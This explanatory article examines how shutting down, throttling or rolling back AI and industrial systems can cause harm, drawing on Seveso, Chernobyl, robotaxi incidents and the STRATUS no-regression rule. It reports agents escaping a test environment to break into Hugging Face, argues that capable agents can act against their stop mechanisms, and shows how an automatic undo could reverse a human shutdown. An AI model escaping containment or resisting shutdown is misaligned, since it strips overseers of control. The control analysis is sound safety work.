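# How emergency shutdown, throttling or rollback can make an AI system worse, and how to prevent it

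## Why stopping a system is not always safe

An emergency measure is any action to limit harm from a running system. The operators of an AI system can throttle it, which reduces the requests, computing power or capabilities available to it without stopping it. They can also stop it outright, roll it back to an earlier version or recorded state, withdraw it from its users, or cut its power. Interest in such measures has grown as AI systems have begun to act on their own. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that AI companies are already building "emergency brakes".

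Shutting down, throttling or rolling back an AI system can itself do harm. The system may be controlling a danger, be partway through a task, or be carrying a load that other systems would have to take over, and interrupting it in any of these situations can cause an accident. This risk is seldom a reason to leave a dangerous system running. Engineers in older industries decide in advance what state a system should end up in and what must keep working until it gets there, so that whoever orders a stop can do so immediately.

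### Measures, failures and safe states

Each measure has an everyday equivalent. A phone that slows its processor when it gets too hot is throttling. Pressing the red button on an escalator is an emergency stop, and unplugging a toaster is a power cut. A writer who goes back to yesterday's copy of a document because today's is spoiled has rolled it back, and loses today's good paragraphs along with the bad ones. A supermarket that takes a suspect baby formula off its shelves has withdrawn it, but parents still need something to feed their babies that evening.

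A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain for a stated time without unacceptable harm. A car with its engine off is in a safe state if it is parked with the handbrake on, but not if it is standing in the fast lane of a motorway. The stated time matters too, because a full freezer keeps food safe for a day or two without power, but not for a week.

A fail-safe design puts a system into a safe state when it fails or loses power. In most lifts, an electric current holds the brake open against springs, so the springs clamp the brake shut when the current fails. A fail-operational design keeps an essential function running after a failure, because losing the function would be dangerous. An airliner that loses one engine must keep flying on the other because it cannot safely shut down in mid-air. Cutting the power therefore makes a system safe only if someone has designed its unpowered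 state to be safe.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1 divides machine stops into three categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots describes in its manual page *Stop Categories*. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In a category 1 stop, it comes to rest in a controlled way and then loses power. In a category 2 stop, it comes to rest in a controlled way and its drives keep their power. NFPA 79, the US National Fire Protection Association's safety standard for industrial machines, uses the same categories, according to *how machines stop in emergency situations* in the trade magazine Control Design.

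A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can be the slowest kind of stop. A heavy circular saw blade coasts when the current is cut, but stops sooner if the current stays on long enough to brake it. A robot arm holding an engine block overhead will drop it if the power is cut and the arm has no mechanical brake. Keeping the power on holds the block up, but a faulty signal could set the arm moving again.

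Standard-setters have treated that last risk as serious. The main standard on emergency stops is ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its first edition, *Safety of machinery* (1996), allowed only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, both of which end with the power off. The choice between them depended on a risk assessment of the particular machine. EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 allows a stop with the power on where operations require it, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. An AI system that its operators have paused with its memory and account access intact is much like a category 2 machine, in that nothing drops but it can start again.

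### Machinery and workplace rules

The no-regression requirement is that an emergency measure must not leave the system worse off than a stated baseline. Machine designers have followed a version of it for decades. The current edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires an emergency stop to halt hazardous movements "without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention". ISO adds that the stop must not weaken other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people, and that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running. One of its examples is the magnetic chuck, an electromagnet that grips a steel workpiece. If the chuck loses current while the workpiece is spinning, the workpiece flies off.

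The next clause in the ISO standard requires a design in which the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to consider the effects of pressing it. This is compatible with the no-regression requirement because the designer considers those effects months or years ahead and builds the machine accordingly, so the operator, who has only seconds to act, does not have to. Applying the no-regression requirement to AI without this second clause would give operators a reason to hesitate over a duty that belongs to designers.

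The EU Machinery Regulation has a similar rule. An emergency stop device must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Under a separate clause, neither the loss of power nor its return may lead to a hazardous situation, and no part of the machine, or piece that it holds, may fall or fly out. Even when technicians isolate a machine from its energy sources for maintenance, certain circuits may stay live to hold parts or protect information. Both ISO and the EU also exempt machines from needing an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk. However, neither text explains how to measure "additional" risks, which a checkable rule for AI would need to do.

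Under 29 U.S.C. 662(a), reproduced in the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, a federal court can order people out of a workplace where death or serious injury threatens immediately. The order must exempt those needed to remove the danger, to keep a continuous process able to resume without a complete halt, or, where a halt is necessary, to allow it to happen "in a safe and orderly manner". Strictly, this is an exception to an evacuation order, although *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites the words as a requirement that the halt itself be safe. The federal rules on process safety, which Perez also cites, impose a more direct duty by assigning emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" and calling for it to be both safe and timely.

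### Seveso, Lac-Mégantic and Chernobyl

On Saturday 10 July 1976, a chemical reactor near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin several hours after its operators had shut it down. According to Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who wrote about industrial accidents, the operators left a batch of trichlorophenol unfinished as the plant closed for the weekend, with the solvent only partly distilled off. The batch was at about 158°C, well below the temperature at which anyone expected a runaway reaction. The reactor was heated by exhaust steam from a turbine. Because other units were also winding down, the turbine was running at reduced load and its steam was much hotter than usual, at about 300°C. The reactor wall above the liquid reached that temperature. The operators shut off the steam and, 15 minutes later, the stirrer. Heat from the wall then passed into the top layer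 of the liquid, and without stirring it did not spread through the rest of the batch. A slow reaction began in that layer, and the heat it produced made it speed up until, about seven hours after the shutdown, the pressure burst a safety disc.

On a normal day, turning off the heat, turning off the stirrer and going home would each be cautious. But this batch would have been safe to leave only at the end of the process, and the operators left it before then, when the stirrer should have stayed on.

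At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, shutting down a locomotive disabled a train's air brakes. Nobody had thought of keeping the engine running as a safety function. Perez recounts that on the evening of 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. This dealt with the fire but left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and the pressure leaked away. Just before one in the morning the train began to roll, and at about 1:15 it derailed in the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.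 Canadian and American regulators responded with orders about how to secure a train once it has stopped.

A stopping mechanism can also make things worse in its first few seconds, as happened at Chernobyl. The standard account is INSAG-7, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's 1992 report. A control rod slows a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that carry the chain reaction from one atom to the next. In the Chernobyl design, a length of graphite hung beneath each rod. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, and it kept water out of the channel while the rod was up so that lowering the rod would make a bigger difference. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when a rod was fully raised, a little over a metre of water remained at the bottom of the channel. When the rod started down, the graphite replaced that water, and the chain reaction at the bottom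 of the core sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived.

The Chernobyl reactor was safe with its control rods fully inserted, but lowering them could first strengthen the reaction. The effect was small when only a few rods moved. On 26 April 1986, however, operators had raised nearly all of them during a test. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods went down together. They needed close to twenty seconds to travel the full distance, but within a few seconds power surged and destroyed the reactor. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive contributing factor. It did not consider the rods the only cause, because the reactor was already unstable: the reaction grew stronger as cooling water turned to steam. INSAG also recorded that engineers had seen the same rod effect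 at a plant in Lithuania in 1983.

### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez sorts stops into four kinds by their typical setting. The escalator is the simplest, because anyone can see the hazard, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. Even here, people can fail to stop a system that is dangerous (a missed stop) or halt one that is not (a false stop). In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. False stops can also hurt people, because an escalator's emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once left its stop buttons unpublicised for fear that pranksters would press them, which made missed stops more likely. It ordered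 prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

A process plant has to be shut down in a set order, because a refinery or reactor holds heat, pressure and reactive material that an abrupt halt can release. Plants therefore rely on trained operators and on automatic systems that move valves to set positions when a reading crosses a threshold. These systems are commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards the safe state. None of this helps if nobody recognises the trigger for a shutdown. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed the alarms to a familiar fault, and four workers died in a release of toxic gas.

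Stopping a train can endanger other people on the line, because a stopped train is an obstacle for the one behind it. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stopped train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. When someone pulls the passenger alarm between stations, current British trains keep moving and the driver chooses where to stop, because passengers can get out more safely at a platform than in a tunnel. But passengers may act on their own if the alarm seems to do nothing. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

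Perez's fourth setting is agentic AI. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps. Its work runs across a model, a controlling program, cloud services and other firms' systems. According to Perez, the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of this work, but none can stop all of it. A halted agent also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and somebody has to close each of them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which stopped the intrusion there without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

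Perez argues that agents differ from any train or reactor because a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act against that mechanism. He grants that the experiments behind this claim show that the behaviour is possible but not that it is common. He also declines to rank the four kinds of system by difficulty, because a plant and a railway are hard to stop in different places, and an agent can be hard to stop in all of them at once.

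Perez worries more about systems that are not stopped when they should be. He used two language models from different laboratories to code some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm. Of the 1,213 reports he kept, roughly 80 percent were coded as showing no stop of any kind. But the database probably omits cases in which a timely stop prevented harm, and in some of the cases it includes, nobody could have stopped anything. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these reports that the industry stops its systems too readily.

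### How a measure does damage

Stopping a system can leave work dangerously unfinished, as happened at Seveso. If an agent moving money between two accounts is stopped after debiting the first but before crediting the second, the books are left wrong. They would have been right if it had stopped before or after the transfer. Because the damage depends on timing, a measure that passed a hundred tests on an idle system may still cause it on a busy one.

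The train at Lac-Mégantic rolled away because a shutdown removed a function that was holding it in place. A misbehaving part may also be one that something else depends on, and people often discover this only after shutting it down. If a hospital switches off a faulty program that sorts incoming scans by urgency, the scans will not be sorted at all unless staff have a fallback, meaning a substitute system or procedure. Fallbacks also get worse when they go unused. Nurses who have not sorted scans by hand for three years will be slow at it on the first night.

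Stopping part of a system can overload the rest. Suppose three servers share requests and each runs at 70 percent of capacity. If engineers stop one because it is returning bad answers, the load on the other two rises to 105 percent each. If they fail, a fault in one server becomes an outage of the whole service. Throttling can also cause an overload when programs retry refused requests.

Rolling back to an earlier version restores any weakness that the update fixed, and attackers may have since learned about that weakness from the update's release notes. The older version may also fail in new ways if records are now in a format it cannot read or if the tools it uses have changed.

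## Defining "worse" so that it can be checked

To tell whether an emergency measure has made a system worse, engineers need a number that measures the system's condition before and after. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a number and a rule for using it. STRATUS is a team of AI agents that repairs cloud services, programs that run across many machines in a data centre. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth undoes repairs that go badly. No human approves each step, so a mistaken repair could make the failure worse before anyone noticed.

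Chen and colleagues call their rule Transactional No-Regression. In database engineering, a transaction is a group of steps that either all take effect or none do, such as the debit and credit in a bank transfer. The researchers wrote the rule for repairs, but a throttle or a rollback is also a series of commands to a running system, so engineers can check it in the same way.

### The severity formula

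Severity is a number that says how bad a system's condition is. For a system in state s, Chen and colleagues define it as

μ(s) = w₁ × A + w₂ × V + w₃ × L

A is the number of active alerts. V is the number of broken service-level agreements, which are promises to customers such as answering 99 percent of requests within a second. L is lost capacity, measured by the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can be any positive numbers. A completely unavailable system has infinite severity.

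Suppose we measure severity by counting each alert as 1, each broken agreement as 3 and each lost machine as 2. A service with four alerts, three broken agreements and one lost machine has a severity of 4 + 9 + 2 = 15. A repair then clears two alerts and restores one agreement, but takes three more machines out of service. Severity is now 2 + 6 + 8 = 16, so the repair made things slightly worse. If a lost machine counted as 1 instead of 2, the same repair would have lowered severity from 14 to 12. Operators should therefore set the weights before an incident, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to get the verdict they want.

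### Checkpoint, execute, commit or abort

Before the repair agent changes anything, it records the state of the system as a checkpoint. It then runs its planned commands in order and recalculates the severity. If the system is still available and severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the agent commits, meaning the changes stand. Otherwise it aborts, and the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

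The rule rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system. A lock keeps the others out.
- Undo is faithful, meaning that it restores the checkpoint exactly.
- A transaction contains at most K commands. Chen and colleagues set K at 20, after tests in which agents gained little from more than about 15 steps.

STRATUS keeps a list of the agent's changes and undoes them starting with the latest. It blocks commands that can't be undone or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

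From these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity between transactions never rises above b, its level when the failure was first detected. Severity starts at b, and none of the three possible kinds of step can leave it above b. When an agent only reads information, severity stays the same. When a transaction commits, severity is no higher than it was just before. When a transaction aborts, undo restores the previous state, in which severity was already no higher than b.

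The working rule is stricter than the theorem because the agent compares each transaction with the state just before it. For example, after a repair lowers severity from 15 to 11, the agent must undo a later repair that raises it to 13, even though 13 is still below 15.

But the proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents are only observing it. In a real outage, queues grow and disks fill up during diagnosis, so severity can exceed b even if every agent obeys the rule. Faithful undo is another strong assumption, because undo has to work even after a repair has crashed the whole system.

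### What users live through

In one of the paper's examples, the agent upgrades a program by shutting down every running copy, changing the software and starting three new copies. Severity rises from 15 to 22 while the program is down, then falls to 11, and the agent commits the change. In another example, the agent installs an image (a packaged version of the program) that does not work. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent brings it back to 15.

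Chen and colleagues call the values in between hidden because other agents do not see them. Users are still affected by the 22 and the 30. A customer who tries to log in at that moment gets an error message, and the time they lose cannot be recovered by the undo.

Multiplying severity by time measures this harm. Suppose the bad upgrade spends ten minutes at 24 and ten at 30, when the service would otherwise have stayed at 15. The extra harm is 9 × 10 + 15 × 10 = 240 severity-minutes. STRATUS allows up to nine retries, so if the first attempt and every retry failed this way, they would add 2,400 severity-minutes, while the visible record would show 15 throughout. The good upgrade also adds 70 severity-minutes by spending ten minutes at 22, but the drop to 11 offsets them in about eighteen minutes.

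The limit of K commands does not cap this harm, because a single command can be slow or very damaging. An emergency measure on a service people rely on also needs a limit on peak harm. For example, a ceiling of 25 would have allowed the good upgrade and caught the bad one before it reached 30.

### Tests on AIOpsLab and ITBench

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Both deliberately break a working cloud service and test whether an AI agent can fix it. The researchers used three language models, then repeated the tests on GPT-4o with parts of the method removed.

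| Share of problems solved | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STRATUS with GPT-4o | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 19.4% |
| STRATUS with Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| The benchmark's own agent with GPT-4o | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS with GPT-4o, retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with GPT-4o, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

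On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it. Without undo, retrying helped little because each attempt started from the faulty state left by the last one. On ITBench, undo made no difference. Restarting the failing programs was enough to clear the alerts in eight of the eighteen problems, so the agent seldom did anything that needed undoing.

The evidence for undo in these tests therefore comes from thirteen problems and one model. The tests measured how often STRATUS fixed the service, along with time, steps and cost, but not how often an agent left the service worse than it found it, which the rule is meant to prevent.

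*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by a team that includes some of the STRATUS researchers, gives more mixed support. The team ran STRATUS on 90 problems with the newer model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fixed 78.5 percent, the best result of any agent they tried, and they credited undo-and-retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent, fixed 75.6 percent with the same model. When the team added small unrelated faults as noise, STRATUS fell to 61.1 percent while Claude Code fixed 76.3 percent, possibly because a temporary alert from an unrelated fault can make a good repair look bad.

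### Why a complete shutdown always fails the test

An agent that follows Transactional No-Regression as written can never commit a complete shutdown. A shutdown makes the system unavailable, and an unavailable system has infinite severity, which is higher than whatever came before. The undo agent would then restore the checkpoint, switching the system back on.

That is sensible for an online shop with a broken login page. But suppose the system is an AI agent that is copying customer records to a stranger's server. The shop is working, no alert has gone off, and severity is close to zero. If someone shuts the agent down, the undo agent reverses the shutdown and the theft resumes.

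The formula has no term for the danger of continuing. A version for emergency measures could add one, w₄ × D, where D is the harm people are likely to suffer over a stated time if the system stays as it is. It would also have to assign a finite severity to an orderly shutdown and allow it to be committed. Suppose the agent copying records scores 2 on the original formula and 100 for danger. Switched off, it scores 40 for the lost service and 0 for danger. The shutdown lowers severity from 102 to 40, so it passes.

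The same term covers systems that are dangerous to switch off. If a faulty program controls hospital ventilators, being off might score 500, while running with the fault might score 30. The shutdown fails the test until a fallback is ready to take over.

D is a guess, and it determines the result in these examples. Operators can make it less arbitrary by agreeing beforehand on values for situations they can name, such as an agent sending data to an unknown address. They must also decide how to weigh a false stop against a missed one. This arithmetic should not delay or prevent a person from pressing the stop button, since ISO 13850 leaves the effects of pressing it for the designer to consider. Designers can use severity to plan a measure, reviewers can use it to judge one afterwards, and software can use it to undo a bad throttle. Software should not use it to undo a stop that a person ordered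 for safety.

### Worse than what?

Chen and colleagues compare the system after a measure with the system before it. One could instead compare it with the state that engineers would have expected without the measure. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the measure made the system worse.

Suppose an AI assistant is overloaded. Severity is 15, and engineers expect it to reach 40 within half an hour. They throttle the assistant, and half an hour later severity is 20. The STRATUS rule counts this as making things worse and requires them to lift the throttle, which would send severity towards 40. Now suppose the assistant is slow because a supplier's service is down, and the supplier is already fixing it. Engineers expect severity to fall from 15 to 5 without any action. They roll the assistant back anyway, and the disruption leaves severity at 12. The STRATUS rule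 counts the rollback as an improvement because severity is lower than it was before.

| Measure | Severity before | Expected without it | Actual result | Compared with before | Compared with expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throttle during an overload | 15 | 40 | 20 | 5 worse | 20 better |
| Rollback during a supplier's outage | 15 | 5 | 12 | 3 better | 7 worse |

In both cases the expected state gives the more useful answer, but nobody can measure it. An engineer who wants to defend a drastic action can therefore always claim that a catastrophe was coming.

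In a test, researchers can get round this by running the same failure twice. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of a cloud service for 90 minutes and broke it about sixty times. They also ran the service with the same schedule of faults and no agent. In each run they counted the user requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, so the total included harm along the way as well as the final state. They then divided the total with an agent by the total without one, so a score below 100 percent means the agent helped.

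Scores ranged from 77 to 150 percent. Seven of the nineteen combinations of method and model scored above 100, which means users would have been better off if nobody had done anything. One of the seven was a fixed set of rules with no AI. Scores of 101 and 103 may be due to chance, since live systems vary from run to run, but a score of 150 is hard to explain by chance.

In a real emergency, engineers can't observe everything that would have happened without the measure they took. In an overload, they can leave a few servers unthrottled and compare, but they can't leave a few dangerous agents running for the same purpose. The next best option is to write down, before taking the measure, what they expect to happen without it and when. For routine repairs, the state before the repair is a good baseline because software can check it without a forecast. Emergency measures also need to be compared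 with the expected state, because things are usually already getting worse, and a measure that only slows the decline would fail a comparison with the state before.

### Effects that nobody can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring a system exactly: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An email that somebody has read fails the last condition, however good the backups are.

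Even ordinary software can leave traces when an action is undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, creating and then deleting a table in a small database left behind an empty internal table. The standard way of reversing a saved change in Git, which most developers use to track versions of their code, failed to restore everything when the change was part of an unfinished merge. Neither trace sounds serious, but the proof assumes that the earlier state is restored exactly.

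Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that AI agents use by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 that change anything, they put 115 in the least reversible class. The labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with an AI assistant agreed with only about half of a sample of them. Still, blocking every command that has no undo, as STRATUS does, could leave many agents unable to do much.

Retrying after an undo can also repeat actions that the undo could not reverse. If an agent confirms a booking, goes back to a checkpoint and tries again, it may confirm the booking twice. In a stress test reported in *Atomix* (2026), 25 percent of runs ended cleanly with checkpoints and retries, compared with 65 percent with a fuller transaction system. When an action cannot be undone, the best remedy may be a compensating action, such as a refund.

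*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) objects that STRATUS's verdict is only commit or abort, and that people can inspect the rollback path only after the agent has acted. The second objection is a little unfair, since STRATUS refuses in advance any command that can't be undone. But it does not show anyone the whole rollback path before starting.

POLAR first searches for that path back and scores each step on it between 0 and 1. A perfect reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. The whole plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any plan that scores below 0.80.

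Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. With the airline, four of the six models completed more tasks under POLAR, but the two strongest completed fewer. Across all three settings, results improved in only eight of eighteen cases. The researchers measured completed tasks, so the results do not show how much harm POLAR prevented. They do show that refusing irreversible actions can reduce the number of tasks agents complete, and the reduction seems to be larger for capable agents.

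### Several writers at once

The lock in STRATUS applies to its own agents, but engineers, other companies' software and automatic systems that add servers when traffic rises may also be changing the same service. Restoring a checkpoint can then wipe out their work. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated agent edit a file and a simulated colleague then change another paragraph. Restoring the original file undid the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's. Merging the two versions paragraph by paragraph kept the colleague's work, but when both had edited the same passage, the merge could not resolve the conflict.

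*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labelling every change with the task that made it, so an operator can abort one agent without undoing another's work. It leaves open when to roll back and when to let an agent repair its own half-finished work.

Locking out other agents while one works is safer but slow. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on shared systems. Without coordination, only 13 percent of trials ended correctly. With conventional locks, the agents blocked one another so often that they finished barely faster than if they had taken turns. The researchers then told each agent when another had changed something relevant and let it correct its own plan. This was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and nearly as accurate, but it relies on the agents to judge which changes matter.

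The lock could also delay an emergency stop. If a repair agent holds the lock for up to twenty commands, a stop that has to wait for its release could come too late. A safety stop must be able to break the lock, even if that leaves the repair unfinished.

### Harms missing from the number

In one trial by Lyu and colleagues, one agent was replacing a bad software image on three services while another was preparing a trial copy of one of those services for the next release. The first agent listed the services to fix before the trial copy existed, and the second copied the bad image just before the first replaced it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad image. It had no users yet, so it raised no alarm, and the severity formula showed nothing wrong. The fault would have appeared only when the next release sent customers to the copy.

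Restarting a program can hide a fault in the same way. In the ITBench problems that a restart could solve, the restart cleared the alert, but Clark and colleagues point out that it left the defect in place. Chen and colleagues accept that restarting may not work outside a test, where a wrong setting or a broken disk is still there afterwards. They also warn that slow damage from an agent's changes can go unnoticed if it doesn't set off an alert.

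The formula counts alerts, so anything that stops alerts lowers the calculated severity. A power cut that shuts down the monitoring equipment along with the servers could reduce the count to zero. Engineers can guard against this by treating a missing reading as a bad one. They can also measure severity again an hour and a day after the intervention, when a trial copy may have gone live or a restarted program may have failed again.

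Detecting some harms requires checking the AI system's answers. A system that gives wrong medical advice quickly and politely breaks no service agreement, and if its advice gets worse after a rollback, the measured severity does not change.

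## Choosing the state in which to stop

If switching a system off would do more harm than leaving it running, as with a program that controls hospital ventilators, its designers need to choose another state for it to stop in. The right choice depends on what the system is doing when it is told to stop, so most systems need more than one safe state.

### A procedure in four steps

1. List what the system does in each operating mode. A driverless car steers and brakes on the road, but does almost nothing when parked.
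2. Ask what happens to people if each function ceases. The list should include functions that nobody intended, like the running locomotive that kept the air brakes working at Lac-Mégantic.
3. Set how long people can do without each function before the harm becomes unacceptable. Business-continuity planners call this the maximum tolerable period of disruption.
4. Choose off, hold, reduced operation or handover to a person.

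A system on hold takes no new action but keeps its power and memory, like a machine after a category 2 stop. A system in reduced operation performs only the functions that people can't do without, such as steering a car slowly to the next exit. In a handover, a person takes over the system's function.

The table applies these steps to three systems. The times are rough guesses, and a real hospital or car maker would have to set its own.

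| System and mode | If the function ceases | Tolerable absence | State to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot answering general questions | Users look elsewhere | Days | Off, with a notice |
| Chatbot talking to someone who has mentioned suicide | A person in crisis gets no reply | Under a minute | Handover to a crisis line |
| Hospital triage aid ranking emergency patients by urgency | Urgent patients wait behind minor cases | 15 minutes | Handover to a nurse |
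| Driverless car, parked | Nothing | Days | Off |
| Driverless car at motorway speed | The car crashes | Under a second | Reduced operation until it is off the road, then hold |
| Driverless car that has just hit someone | The car may roll over the person | None | Hold, and call a person |

A handover works only if the time to notice the stop plus the time for a person to get started is shorter than the tolerable absence. If hospital staff notice within 5 minutes and a nurse needs another 8 to begin sorting patients by hand, the gap is 13 minutes, within the limit of 15. If the only free nurse at night needs 20 minutes, the gap is 25 and the handover fails. The hospital then needs some reduced operation until she arrives, such as a screen that flags dangerous heart rates by a fixed rule.

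Designers should then repeat the exercise with the system in a different place, and again with every copy stopping at once. Driverless cars have had trouble in both situations.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers who work on automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state in which a car should end an abandoned trip. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 rules for driverless cars, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This definition is close to the one in J3016, the standard vocabulary of the engineering association SAE International. A car can reach this condition by stopping in its lane or pulling over.

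In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out that the risk in J3016's "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope. The definition also covers only the risk of a crash, so a car parked across the doors of a fire station would meet it. It sets no time limit either, whereas a safe state has to remain acceptable for a stated time.

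Some regulators have moved towards a more modest name. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A proposed amendment from May, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

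### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, then fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its front wheel and stopped with her underneath.

Koopman reconstructed the next few seconds from the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise had hired to investigate the technical causes. About a twentieth of a second after the car stopped, its software began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged the woman some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet, but one wheel was slipping because she was trapped, and the software responded by slowing the car to a halt. Remote staff in Arizona had connected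 within five seconds of the collision, but by then the car was already moving again.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software was designed to pull over or stay put after a collision, depending on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled over. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and reported that an updated version would have kept the car stationary. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

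After a collision, pulling over makes sense if the car has only scraped a door, but it causes a second accident if a person is under the car. Software can't always tell these situations apart, so designers have to compare the harm each mistake would do. Suppose they rate the harm of blocking a city lane at 1 and of driving with someone underneath at 1,000. Staying put is then better if the chance that someone is under the car is above 1 in 1,000. In a tunnel with fast traffic, where a stationary car could cause a pile-up, they might rate staying put at 50, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 20. The same sensor readings could therefore justify staying put on a city street and moving in a tunnel.

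Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until its software has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath. He also thinks it should wait briefly for remote staff. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have favoured pulling over because people had heavily criticised the company when its cars stopped and blocked traffic. If he is right, an attempt to avoid blocking traffic contributed to a more harmful stop.

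### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem two years later, when too many of them stayed in place. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for an answer. The company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had far fewer cars on the road, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

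One car waiting a few seconds at a junction does little harm, but during the blackout hundreds of cars were meeting dark signals at the same time. If remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another five. Each car is behaving as designed, but together they are blocking junctions all over the city.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were ordinary traffic delays, and more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself.

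Someone had to retrieve a car at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo had only 829 in the area, so that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

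Emergency crews were supposed to be able to reach Waymo by hotline about a stuck car. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge therefore caused the hotline to fail at the same time as the system it was meant to back up.

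When Waymo suspended the service, it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Being parked is a much better state for a fleet than waiting at junctions, but the order came nearly an hour after the backlog began. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The delayed ambulance makes it hard to accept Waymo's argument, in its filing, that the episode raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address.

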